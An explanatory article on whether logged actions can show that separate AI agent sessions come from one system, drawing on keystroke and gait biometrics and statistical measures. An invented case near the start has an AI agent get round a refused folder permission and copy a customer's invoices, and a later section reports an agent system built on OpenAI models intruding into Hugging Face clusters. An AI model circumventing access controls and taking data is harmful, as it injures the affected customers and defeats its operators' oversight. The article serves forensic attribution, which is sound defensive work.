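# Identifying AI agents by their behaviour: can logged actions show that repeated sessions come from one system?

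## What is being recognised when an AI agent is recognised by its behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, run commands, edit files and send requests to other programs. These actions leave records, and behavioural identification is the attempt to work out from those records which system produced them. Biometric software can already tell people apart, though imperfectly, by how they type or walk. Nearly all the experiments on agents date from 2026. A customer might use the technique to check that they are getting the model they paid for, a website operator might learn what kind of visitor the site has, and an investigator might link separate incidents.

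Here is an invented case of the last kind. A company stores files for other businesses. One Monday night, a new account lists the folders it can see, is denied access to a folder of a customer's invoices, gets around the restriction and copies the folder out. The following Monday, an account with a different name, payment card and network address does much the same to another customer. The requests came seconds apart for hours, so the security staff are fairly sure no human typed them. They want to know whether one system was behind both incidents.

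User accounts cannot settle whether repeated sessions come from one system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that accounts only separate the activities of different users' systems, and one user can open two accounts. That leaves behaviour as the evidence. But "one system" can mean at least five different things here, and evidence that establishes one may be useless for establishing another.

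### The agent and its log

The model is the trained network, fixed by its weights (the numbers set during training), and it chooses what the agent does next. The harness is the software around it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write and repair software, describes a harness as software that assembles the text the model receives, offers it tools, carries out the actions that the permissions allow, and manages feedback and stopping. The agent runs in a loop. The harness sends the task and the history so far, the model requests an action, and the harness executes it and includes the result in the next message.

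One continuous run of this loop on a task or a series of tasks is a session. The ordered, timed record of its actions and their results is a trajectory, which Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, write as a sequence of triples (*s*, *u*, Δ*t*): what the agent observed at a step, what it did, and the time between consecutive actions. A log is whatever part of the trajectory somebody kept. For the first Monday, the file company's log might begin like this:

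| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | List all visible folders | 12 names |
| 02:14:11 | Open the folder "invoices" | Refused |
| 02:14:13 | Open "invoices" through an older version of the interface | Refused |
| 02:14:21 | Search the help pages for "export" | 3 pages |
| 02:14:38 | Export "invoices" as a backup | 212 files |
| 02:14:41 | Count the files in the backup | 212 |

These six lines show some of the agent's habits, though none of them names a source. The agent tried a second way in two seconds after the first refusal, and went to the documentation only when that failed too. Afterwards it counted the files, which the theft did not require. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical description of such habits, with no signal added on purpose. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fingerprints from watermarks, which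 are signals that someone embeds deliberately and later checks for with a key.

The quick second attempt may have come from the model, or the harness may contain a rule that triggers another attempt after any refusal, whichever model is inside. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) argue more generally that one pattern can originate in the model's foundations or in the roles, objectives and rules around it. They suggest varying those surroundings to see whether the pattern persists. This is a sensible test, but it requires control of the agent, which the file company doesn't have.

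The mix also varies widely between agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports how well a classifier could predict a coding agent's next action. It was right 82% of the time for Agentless, whose harness follows a fixed procedure. For Moatless, whose harness constrains the model tightly, accuracy was 73%, and a baseline scored only 8 points lower. For Claude 3.5, which had far more freedom to choose, accuracy was 50%, and the baseline scored 33 points lower. A fingerprint of an Agentless session would presumably reflect mostly the harness.

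### Five levels of "the same system"

The table lists the levels from broadest to narrowest. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any task, and sampling settings control how random its choice of words is.

| Level | What two sessions have in common | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A developer's line of related models | Size, version and everything below |
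| Model version | One particular release | System prompt, settings, harness, operator |
| Configured model | Exact weights, system prompt, numerical precision, sampling settings | Harness, tools, memory, operator |
| Deployment | A configured model in one harness, with its tools and memory, under one operator | The running process |
| Copy | One running process | Only the task and the time |

Suppose two strangers were responsible for the sessions on the two Mondays. Each rented the same popular model, downloaded the same free harness and kept the default settings. Their sessions match at the levels of family, version and configured model, but differ at the level of deployment. The logs may still look very much alike, because the two deployments share almost everything that shapes an agent's behaviour.

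Now suppose that one person ran both sessions but switched to a cheaper model from another developer on the Thursday between them. The operator, harness, tools and aim stayed the same, but the sessions no longer share even a model family, and their logs may resemble each other less than the strangers' logs did. One person can therefore run two sessions whose logs differ, just as two strangers can run sessions whose logs look alike.

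Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the identity of a model, of a configured agent and of a running process. The last and narrowest level raises its own problem because, they observe, one configuration may run as thousands of processes at the same time. It hardly matters to the file company which of forty copies took the invoices, but it could matter a lot to the operator if a hostile web page had hijacked only one of them. Chan and colleagues want identifiers at about this level for similar reasons. Their unit, the instance, is roughly one chat session of one user, since two instances of the same system can behave differently after different instructions, a hijacking or a malfunction.

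People who manage risk tend to identify an agent by its deployment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a reliability record for each deployment of an agent in finance. A deployment's identity includes at least the model and version, the harness and its policies, the catalogue of tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the period in which that configuration was in force. The reasoning is that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. This rule suits a bank but is awkward for an investigator, because it means the person who changed models on Thursday was running a new deployment by the second Monday.

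The levels also do not always nest as the table implies. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent keeps its memory, identity record and code while the model, harness and host machine change. Such an agent could move to another model family and still, in a reasonable sense, be the same agent. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one by one. They ask when an agent becomes a different one if it receives new weights, then a new system prompt, then a new context. Copying raises the opposite problem, since two copies can have an equal claim to be the original. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers proposes that the user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to one thread of memory.

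Investigators cannot use a fingerprint to decide which of these senses should count. Arbel and colleagues want to sort agents by their goals so that legal penalties fall on the right agent. They warn that behaviour is a poor guide to goals, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one. An investigator has to choose the level first, then check whether behaviour differs at that level.

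### Four recognition tasks

Verification starts from a claim about what is running. In the setting Wang and colleagues study, a developer pays for a named model and worries that the remote service has quietly substituted another. The developer first collects labelled sessions from a trusted source, which is called enrolment, then runs the same test tasks through the service and compares the behaviour. If it fits an enrolled model well enough, the result supports the claim when that model is consistent with the claim and contradicts it otherwise. If it fits none of the enrolled models, the verdict is "unknown". Wang and colleagues note that a claim may concern a model family, a version, a service's address or the routing of a single request, and that evidence at one of these levels does not prove a claim at another.

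Closed-set identification picks the source of a session from a fixed list of candidates, with no claimed identity to check. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on sessions from 14 models driving a web browser, then used them to identify which of the 14 had produced each new session. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Because a closed-set classifier always picks a name from its list, it will misidentify any session from a fifteenth model.

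Open-set identification therefore adds the answer "none of these", and success at the closed-set task does not carry over to it. Of the models on its list, Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier recognised Seed-2.0-Lite best. When they left that model out of the training data and tested whether the classifier would flag its sessions as unfamiliar, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A model whose behaviour is distinctive among known candidates will apparently not always be flagged as unfamiliar by a classifier trained without it.

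The file company has neither a claim nor a list, so its problem is session linkage, which means deciding whether two sessions have a common source without having to identify it. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) define the output as either a score for each pair of sessions or a division of all the sessions into groups, neither of which requires a name. Their method compares the sequence of tool calls and the style of the prompts to link sessions to an outside attacker who plants malicious instructions in several of an organisation's agents. In the file company's case, the agent is the intruder rather than the victim, so a linkage score that works for their problem may not work for the company's.

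Linking sessions also assumes a level at which they count as the same, even if nobody states it. If engineers tune a score on pairs of sessions labelled "same" whenever the model is the same, it will link the two strangers of the earlier example, which is correct under that labelling. The security staff would then report one culprit where there were two. Liu and colleagues call this kind of error a false match, and they call the rejection of a true connection a false miss. Any identity check has to control both. Liu and colleagues add that conclusions from similarity are generally probabilistic and lack the guarantee that cryptography can give.

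### Who sees which part of the record

The operator, who runs the harness, can keep nearly the whole trajectory: the messages, the requests for action, the results and the changes to files. But an operator who rents the model cannot see its weights or how the service routes requests sent to its address, so the developer in Wang and colleagues' setting needs a test.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the company providing the model logs the input and output of every call, with the time, a session identifier and the customer's account. The company does not see the agent's tools, or what the agent does in the outside world with the model's replies. A website can record even less. The script that Lugoloobi and colleagues placed in web pages recorded clicks and their positions, scrolling, key presses, page changes and the time of each in milliseconds,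 but not what the model wrote. An organisation that sends all its agents' traffic through one gateway can see more. Park and colleagues describe a gateway that can record prompts, tool calls, rough outcomes and timings across agents that belong to separate teams.

So the party that suffers the harm usually has only the record of the actions, and the provider has only the account. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, and an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how large it can be. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an agent system worked its way through several internal clusters over a weekend, operating from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Investigators used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. They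 thought the harness looked like one for security research, but they did not know which model was behind it, or even whether the model was rented or one that anybody can download.

Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the attack had come from a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so no single model was responsible. Its security team had noticed anomalous activity during an internal test of hacking ability. Chocron and colleagues stress that the attack was attributed only when the two companies' investigations came together, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The disclosure mentions no comparison of the log with sessions from known models, so the episode is weak evidence about what a fingerprint would have found. It does show how much skilled readers can learn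 from a very full log when they have nothing to compare it with.

At every level and in all four tasks, comparison helps only if a source resembles itself more than it resembles other sources. Typing and walking meet this condition well enough to be useful, because one person varies less from day to day than people vary from each other. With agents, both consistency within a source and difference between sources are in doubt. Otsuka and colleagues deny that an agent has any stable behavioural anchor, because the same input can produce different outputs and an operator can change the configuration between enrolment and the act in question. There is also no reason to expect two copies of one deployment to behave differently from each other. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the models they could recognise almost perfectly as both consistent from session to session and distinct from the rest.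 The file company faces a stricter test, because its two Monday sessions would have to resemble each other more than either resembles the sessions of other people who run the same model in the same harness.

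## How do typing and walking identify a person, and how reliably?

Systems that recognise people by their typing or walk all follow roughly the same steps. They record the behaviour, turn the recording into numbers, compare those numbers with the ones from enrolment, and accept or reject the match. Researchers have tested these systems on hundreds of thousands of typists and tens of thousands of walkers. The results show how consistently a source must behave to be recognised, and how far a good score can fall in more realistic tests.

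### From key presses to a score

Keystroke dynamics is the study of telling people apart by their typing rhythm. The raw data are the times at which a typist presses and releases each key. Killourhy and Maxion, in *Keystroke Dynamics*, give an example from a password that begins with a full stop and a "t". The typist held the full stop for 149 milliseconds and pressed the "t" 249 milliseconds after letting go, so the two presses were 398 milliseconds apart. The time between releasing one key and pressing the next can be negative, because people often press the next key before they have released the last one.

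In a fixed-text system, the person types the same thing every time, usually a password, so the software can compare each interval between keystrokes with the same interval recorded at enrolment. A free-text system lets the person type anything, so the software has the harder task of finding what stays constant in their rhythm as the letters change.

Killourhy and Maxion's experiment, published in 2009, used fixed text. Each of 51 people typed the password .tie5Roanl 400 times, over eight sittings at least a day apart, so the data include some of each person's day-to-day variation. The researchers then tested 14 detection methods, using each one to build a profile of one typist from that person's first 200 attempts and to score the other 200 along with five attempts by each of the other 50 people. They repeated this with every typist as the genuine user.

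The best method was one of the simplest. It averages each interval over the enrolment attempts, measures how far a new attempt differs from each average, divides each difference by the typist's usual variation in that interval, and adds up the results. A difference of 30 milliseconds therefore counts for much more where the typist is steady than where they are erratic.

The sum is a score, and the system rejects any attempt that scores above a chosen threshold. The false accept rate is the proportion of impostors' attempts that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the proportion of genuine attempts that it rejects. A stricter (lower) threshold reduces the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is convenient for comparing systems, but an investigator who fears accusing the wrong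 person would choose a stricter threshold.

The best method had an equal error rate of 9.6%, averaged over the 51 typists. The standard deviation across typists was 6.9 percentage points, so it worked far better for some people than for others. One neural network had an equal error rate of 82.8%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The equal error rate depends on how far the scores for two recordings of the same person lie from the scores for recordings of different people. The separation measure *d′* ("d-prime") puts a number on this:

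*d′* = (distance between the mean same-person score and the mean different-person score) / (pooled spread of the scores)

The pooled spread combines the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. If same-person scores average 70, different-person scores average 40, and both sets have a standard deviation of 10, *d′* is 3. When both sets form bell curves of equal width, a *d′* of 2 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 16%, a *d′* of 3 to about 7%, and a *d′* of 4 to about 2%.

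### Must a person vary less than people differ?

Take the time for which people hold one particular key. Suppose that different people's averages have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, while one person's attempts scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 10. Squaring these gives a between-person variance *B* of 400 and a within-person variance *W* of 100. The share of the variance that lies between people is then

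*B* / (*B* + *W*) = 400 / 500 = 0.8

Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation. Friedman, Nixon and Komogortsev (2017) proposed it in *Method to assess the temporal persistence of potential biometric features* as a measure of how stable a biometric feature is. They used 14 datasets, most of them on eye movements, walking and faces. In 12 of these, they got the lowest error by keeping only the features with the highest shares. Their two sets of walking features had average shares of 0.70 and 0.88, though the recordings were often only a minute apart.

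In a later paper, *Why Temporal Persistence of Biometric Features, as Assessed by the Intraclass Correlation*, Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2020) explain why high shares help. They found that more stable features raise the similarity scores between recordings of the same person and bring those scores closer together, while the typical score between different people hardly changes.

A share of 0.8 is far too low to identify a person from the hold time of one key alone, even though it meets the usual requirement that one person vary less than people vary from each other (a share above 0.5). The difference between two attempts has a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds when the same person makes both (the square root of 2*W*), and about 32 when different people do (the square root of 2*B* + 2*W*). If the variation follows a bell curve, a system that accepts any difference below 14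 milliseconds will reject about a third of genuine attempts and accept about a third of impostors.

A share below 0.5 doesn't rule out identification, because averaging several samples can raise it. Suppose *B* is 100 and *W* is 400, so the share is 0.2. Averaging *k* independent samples reduces *W* to *W*/*k*, so with 16 samples *W* falls to 25 and the share rises to 0.8.

Weak features can also identify people if enough of them are combined. In *The Linear Relationship between Temporal Persistence, Number of Independent Features*, Friedman, Stern and Komogortsev (2019) generated artificial features for 10,000 simulated people and counted how many it took to bring the equal error rate below various targets. When each feature had a share of 0.95, five were enough to get below 5%. When the share was 0.35, each feature varied more within a person than between people, but 82 features still got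 below 5% and 281 got below 0.1%. With features like these, *d′* grows roughly with the square root of their number, so doubling *d′* takes about four times as many features.

The slogan therefore applies, if at all, to the whole measurement. Once a system has combined all its samples and features, recordings of one person have to resemble each other more than recordings of different people do, but no single feature has to meet that requirement on its own.

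This result depends heavily on the features being independent, however. The simulated features were independent by design, but a tired typist may slow down on every key at once, and then the twentieth slow interval adds little information to the first. Averaging also helps less when attempts vary together. Suppose that, of the *W* of 100 in the first example, 60 comes from differences between days and 40 from differences between attempts within a day. Averaging 20 attempts from a single day leaves a variance of 60 + 40/20 = 62, while averaging one attempt from each of 20 days leaves 100/20 = 5.

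The file company with its two Monday logs has the same problem. Thousands of requests from one night can show very precisely how the agent behaved that night, but not how much its behaviour would vary by the following week.

### Many typists, one sitting each

The largest keystroke studies use free text, or something close to it. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) lists a 1997 study that identified 31 people from free text with only 23% accuracy. The paper's own system is a neural network that receives five numbers for every keystroke: which key it was, how long the typist held it, and three intervals between that key and the next. The network condenses each sentence into 128 numbers. During training it receives three sentences at a time, two from one person and one from somebody else, and the training adjusts it until the numbers for the first two are closer to each other than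 either set is to the third. It can then compare people who were not in the training data by measuring the distance between the numbers for their sentences.

The data came from visitors to a web page who memorised and typed 15 short English sentences. Acien and colleagues trained the network for physical keyboards on 68,000 people and tested it on others. With five enrolment sentences per person and 50 keystrokes per sentence, the equal error rate for 1,000 people was 2.2% on physical keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens. As averaging would suggest, more enrolment sentences lowered the rate, from 5.4% with one sentence to 1.6% with ten on physical keyboards. Testing on 100,000 people instead of 1,000 raised the error rate only slightly.

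Identifying one person among many was much harder than verifying a claimed identity. When the system had to choose among 1,000 people, its first choice was right 67.4% of the time on physical keyboards and 25.5% on touchscreens. Verification requires only one comparison, but here any of the 999 other people could match more closely than the right one. On physical keyboards, the right person was nearly always in the top 50, so the system can produce a shortlist more reliably than it can name one person.

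The 2.2% figure is also optimistic, because Acien and colleagues calculated the error rate separately for each person and then averaged the results, which in effect gives everyone their own best threshold. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. It describes an open competition using the same collection of typing data, from over 185,000 people, with 15,000 people held back for the test on physical keyboards. The winning system had an equal error rate of 0.77% with a separate threshold for each person and 3.33% with one threshold for everybody. The separate thresholds came from the test scores themselves, which nobody would have in advance when checking a new suspect.

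At a stricter threshold that accepted only 1% of impostors, the winning system rejected 12% of genuine attempts. When it accepted only 0.1%, it rejected 44%, and 64% on touchscreens. If the scores had formed two bell curves of equal width, an equal error rate of 3.33% would imply a *d′* of about 3.7, and the system would have rejected only about 28% of genuine attempts at the 0.1% setting. Real scores evidently have fatter tails than those curves, so neither *d′* nor the equal error rate is a safe guide to how a system performs when false matches must be very rare, as they must be when the pool of possible sources is large.

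Errors are also spread unevenly across people, which an average doesn't show. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) studied 736 people and found that the average of the false accept and false reject rates was 1.1%. It was zero for about a fifth of the people and 2.9% for the worst fifth, who accounted for more than half of the total error.

### The same typist weeks later

Each person in Stragapede and colleagues' data typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The within-person variation in those results therefore covers only minutes of typing, on the same keyboard, in the same chair and presumably in the same mood.

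*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognition error changes over a longer period. In each of eight weekly sessions, 85 people typed 40 passwords four times each, and four recognition methods compared each new sample with the person's enrolment. As the gap between the two grew from zero to seven weeks, the best method's equal error rate rose from 14.6% to 25.5%, and the worst method's from 27.2% to 37.1%. On average, each extra week added 1.7 percentage points to the probability of a wrong decision. The methods ranked the same at every gap, so a designer could choose the best one at enrolment and deal with ageing by re-enrolling people periodically.

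| Test on physical keyboards | People in the study or test | Text | Time from enrolment to test | Threshold | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acien and colleagues | 1,000 | Sentences | Minutes | One per person | 2.2% |
| Stragapede and colleagues | 15,000 | Sentences | Minutes | One for all | 3.3% |
| Killourhy and Maxion | 51 | One password | At least a day | One per person | 9.6% |
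| Parkinson and colleagues | 85 | 40 passwords | Same week | One for all | 14.6% |
| Parkinson and colleagues | 85 | 40 passwords | Seven weeks | One for all | 25.5% |

Time can't explain the whole pattern, because the rows differ in too many other ways. Parkinson and colleagues also ran the simple method that did best in Killourhy and Maxion's comparison, and its equal error rate was 21.0% before any ageing, against 9.6% in the original. They attribute the difference to the design of the test but can't say which part of the design. Their neural networks were also trained on few people. The rise in error within their own data is better evidence of the effect of time, because the methods and the people stayed the same. That rise was large, and the error rates were already poor at the start. With all the gaps pooled and a threshold that accepted 1% of impostors, even the best method rejected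 about 80% of genuine attempts.

Eye movements also seem to identify people less reliably as the time between recordings grows. Friedman, Nixon and Komogortsev computed the between-person share of variation for four sets of eye-movement features, using recordings made about 19 minutes apart and about 11 months apart. The average share was lower over the longer gap in three of the four sets, falling from 0.80 to 0.59 in one of them, but the 11-month comparison included far fewer people.

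Changing keyboards has a less certain effect. During the eight weeks, a pandemic lockdown forced Parkinson and colleagues' participants to switch from university computers to their own at home. The switch raised the probability of error by only about half a percentage point. Acien and colleagues found much larger effects, but they tested networks on typing from a different kind of device than the one used in training, without having any typist switch devices. On physical keyboards, a network trained on touchscreen typing had an equal error rate of 21.4%, compared with 2.2% for one trained on physical-keyboard typing.

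They also tested their physical-keyboard network on a dataset of 103 people who had used their computers normally for two and a half years. Its equal error rate was 26.8%, which fell to 17.2% with more data per person. The people who collected the dataset had reached about 10% with a method developed on it, so at least part of the network's error came from conditions that were new to it and not from changes in people's typing.

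### Recognising a walk

Gait recognition usually starts from video. Friedman, Stern and colleagues describe one early method. Software separates the walker from the background in every frame and reduces the figure to a black-and-white silhouette of 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a series of masks, such as a horizontal band near the waist, and tracks what each mask picks out over a full cycle of steps, which gives one curve per mask. The software samples each curve at 30 points and condenses the results into a short list of numbers.

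Newer systems train neural networks on the silhouettes directly. Others fit a model of the body to the video, either a skeleton of joints or a three-dimensional figure, to follow the limbs as well as the outline. A phone or watch can record a walk without a camera, because its motion sensors register acceleration and rotation at each step. All of these systems turn the walk into a set of numbers to compare with those from enrolment.

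Gait researchers mostly report a different score from keystroke researchers. In benchmarks such as those in *GaitKD* (2026), the system compares a new recording with a gallery of known people, and the main result is how often the top match is correct. This is closed-set identification, so the percentages that follow can't be compared directly with an equal error rate.

One widely used benchmark, SUSTech1K, was made outdoors. According to *DPAGait* (2026), it has 25,239 recordings of 1,050 people, taken with cameras and with lidar, which measures distance by laser. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) breaks down the results of a recent system by condition:

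| Condition | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% |
| With an umbrella | 89.5% |
| With a bag | 87.2% |
| Carrying something | 85.3% |
| Changed clothing | 64.0% |
| Night | 28.2% |

Clothing seems to be a general difficulty, since a different system, in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), scored 64.8% in the same condition. The sharp drop at night probably happens because the camera can't see the walker clearly and produces a bad silhouette, and has little to do with how people walk in the dark. A bad silhouette affects the system like any other variation between recordings of the same person.

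Body models recover some of the lost accuracy. *MHRGait* (2026) adds the movement of a fitted body model to a silhouette system, which raises accuracy by 18.4 percentage points with changed clothing and by 28.4 points at night. But a body model on its own can do poorly. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* lists an accuracy of 33.3% for Gait-TR, which uses only the skeleton, even under normal conditions. Errors in locating the joints may partly explain this. The silhouette systems also probably recognise people's build and clothes as much as their movement, which would explain why a new coat lowers their accuracy so much.

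Accuracy can also fall sharply on a dataset the system was not trained on. *Identity World Model* (2026) reports results for Gait-X, a system that uses colour video, on a dataset of 200 people who change their clothes between recordings. After training on other recordings from that dataset, Gait-X was right 82.0% of the time in the hardest clothing condition. *MHRGait* reports how Gait-X did on another dataset, CASIA-B, after the same training. It was right 81.8% of the time when people wore their normal clothes and 28.5% when they wore coats. Apparently, much of what Gait-X learned about changes of clothing in its training data did not carry over to the coats in CASIA-B.

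### One body

Despite this variation, a typist has the same hands in both recordings. Muscles, joints and practised habits change gradually, so an old reference becomes less useful over time, and enrolling the typist again can fix this. Anatomy is even more stable. Parkinson and colleagues mention a study of fingerprints taken from more than 15,000 people over up to twelve years, in which matching scores hardly declined if the images were good. Typing also depends on habit and circumstance, which is presumably why its error rates grew so much in seven weeks.

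A person's movements are also hard to copy. An impostor has to move like that person for the whole recording. A successful imitation counts as a false accept, but the keystroke results above give little idea of how often that would happen, because Killourhy and Maxion, Acien and colleagues, and Stragapede and colleagues all used other participants' ordinary typing as the impostor attempts. Their false accept rates therefore apply to strangers who happen to type alike, and a determined imitator might succeed more often.

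A person can type in only one place at a time, and their body limits how quickly their habits change. An AI agent has no body, so neither limit applies. Its operator can replace the whole model within a week, or start many copies at once, all with the same habits.

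## How is an agent's log turned into a fingerprint?

Software can process an agent's log in the same steps as a recording of someone's typing, with one extra step near the start. Keyboards all have much the same keys, but each harness has its own tools with their own names, so the software has to translate every log into a common set of actions before it can compare them.

### Recording and translating

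*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built to record visiting agents. A script in the pages logs what the visitor does there, while the server logs every request along with details of the encrypted connection. The script holds events in memory and normally sends them only when the visitor leaves the page, because reporting each click at once would mix its own messages with the agent's requests. A gateway between an agent and its tools can keep a simpler record. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) looks for abnormal behaviour using only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls.

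One harness may have a tool for opening files, while another lets the model type a command that prints a file. Both agents are reading, so the translation should label both events "read". The tool's name isn't always enough to identify the action, because an agent can also use typed commands to edit a file or run a test. Wang and colleagues' software therefore checks each call's arguments and result before assigning it an action.

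A coarse set of actions makes agents easier to compare but discards detail. In the file company's log, the intruder's second attempt on the invoices went through an older version of the interface. If the software records this as another failed read, it loses what may be the most unusual habit in the log. *Agent trajectories as programs* instead builds its vocabulary of actions from the data. It starts with single actions and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into one longer action. It stops at 192 entries, roughly the size that best separates the agents.

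### What the features measure

Sessions differ in length, so the next step is to reduce each one to a fixed-length list of numbers. Lugoloobi and colleagues compute 41 numbers from each browsing session, and Wang and colleagues compute 272 from a set of six short coding tasks. The table lists the main types, each of which may reflect the model but could also have other causes.

| Feature | Example | Other possible causes |
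|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Average time between clicks | Speed of the server, delays written into the harness |
| Action frequencies | Share of steps that read files | The task, the tools on offer |
| Transitions | A test straight after an edit | A fixed procedure in the harness |
| Click positions | Spread of clicks across the screen | Page layout, how the harness locates buttons |
| Recovery after errors | Retrying before looking for the cause | Retry rules in the harness, the kind of error |
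| Checking after edits | A test after the last edit | Instructions in the prompt |

Some of the features in the table need careful definition. One of Lugoloobi and colleagues' timing features is the average pause in the second half of a session divided by the average in the first, which shows whether the agent slows down as its history grows. To measure checking, Wang and colleagues record whether the agent runs a test after its final edit, because two agents can run the same number of tests while only one of them tests the finished code. To observe recovery, they make the first test run fail with a harmless temporary error. If the agent never runs the test, they don't count the session as evidence about how it recovers.

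A habit can be very distinctive but too rare to help identify an agent. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, DeepSeek-R1, running in a harness called DARS, went from searching the code to creating a file at 31.6 times the baseline rate. But this made up only 2.2% of its transitions, and its sessions averaged 24 steps, so many sessions probably didn't include it at all. Claude 4's most distinctive transition, from reading one file to reading another, occurred at only five times the baseline rate but made up 60% of its transitions.

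Researchers can find out where a feature comes from by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same. Kang and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three harnesses. In AutoGen, it filled in a form with almost no key presses because that harness enters text directly into the field. In Browser Use, the number of key presses varied widely from run to run. Key-press counts would therefore reveal a good deal about the harness but perhaps little about the model.

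The rhythm of an agent's typing can come from the harness too. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) read the source code of Browser Use and found that it waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond. Logged timings can differ from those set in the code. Their test website measured averages of about 5 and 10 milliseconds respectively, probably because the browser processes waiting keystrokes in bursts.

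Other features reflect the machines involved. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. Kang and colleagues found that this order divided their six agents into two groups almost perfectly. The order probably depends on whether the computer running the browser has hardware support for one of the methods. AutoGen and Browser Use fell into different groups although both ran GPT-5.4-mini.

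The server that runs a model affects the pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models under two serving programs and measured recognition with macro F1. This score runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of sessions attributed to a model that came from it) with recall (the share of a model's sessions that the classifier found), and gives every model equal weight. A classifier that used only timing scored 0.80 to 0.85 when trained under one program and tested under the other, and about 0.94 when its training data covered both. A classifier that used only the content of the actions scored 0.70 to 0.74 in both cases. Timing therefore identified the models more accurately in this test, but it depended more on the server. The researchers did not vary the hardware, which might affect timing more than the serving program does.

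### Enrolment and an agent's own variation

Enrolment requires repeated sessions, because an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences when given the same input repeatedly. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examines which parts of the behaviour vary. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

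Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments the models gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, averaging 0.69. On deliberately vague tasks, the two averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

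The order in which an agent uses its tools should vary less between sessions than the wording of its searches. That order can still be useless for identification, because several models may choose the same obvious one for an easy task. Vague tasks give models more room to differ, but they also make each model less consistent.

Wang and colleagues enrol every model separately in each harness because the same model leaves different traces in different harnesses. A session from a harness that the investigator has never enrolled has no proper reference, even if the model has been enrolled in another harness.

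### Comparing action frequencies

The simplest comparison considers only how often each action occurs. Suppose that agent A spends 60% of its steps reading, 20% editing and 20% testing, while agent B spends 40%, 20% and 40%. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart these two distributions are. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an action is:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

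The sum covers every action *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is the entropy of the two agents' average distribution, minus the average of their separate entropies:

*JSD*(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

The average distribution in the example is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which has an entropy of 1.485 bits. Agent A's entropy is 1.371 bits and agent B's is 1.522, so their average is 1.446. The divergence is 1.485 minus 1.446, or about 0.039 bits.

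The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the agents have no action in common. If a coin toss decides which agent will act, identifying that agent takes one bit of information, and a single action provides 0.039 bits on average. ProcGrep, the software released with *Agent trajectories as programs*, uses the same measure and calculates a divergence of 0.53 bits between runs of one model in two harnesses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a larger vocabulary gives agents more ways to differ.

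Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of actions and doesn't account for how much one agent's behaviour varies between sessions. For example, suppose one 20-step session has 12 reads, 4 edits and 4 tests, and another has 8, 4 and 8. Their divergence is 0.039 bits. If a single agent produced both sessions, choosing each step independently from their average distribution, they would differ at least this much by chance about a third of the time. A small divergence between two short logs is therefore weak evidence that they came from different agents.

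### Scaling by the source's own variation

A different approach builds this variation into the score. The best method in Killourhy and Maxion's typing study did this simply, by dividing each difference by the typist's usual variation in that interval. Agents' features also tend to vary together. Longer sessions contain more reads and more tests, for example, so a rise in both is less surprising than a rise in one and a fall in the other.

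The Mahalanobis distance takes account of this. If *x* is the list of features from a new session and *μ* is the average for an enrolled source, the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

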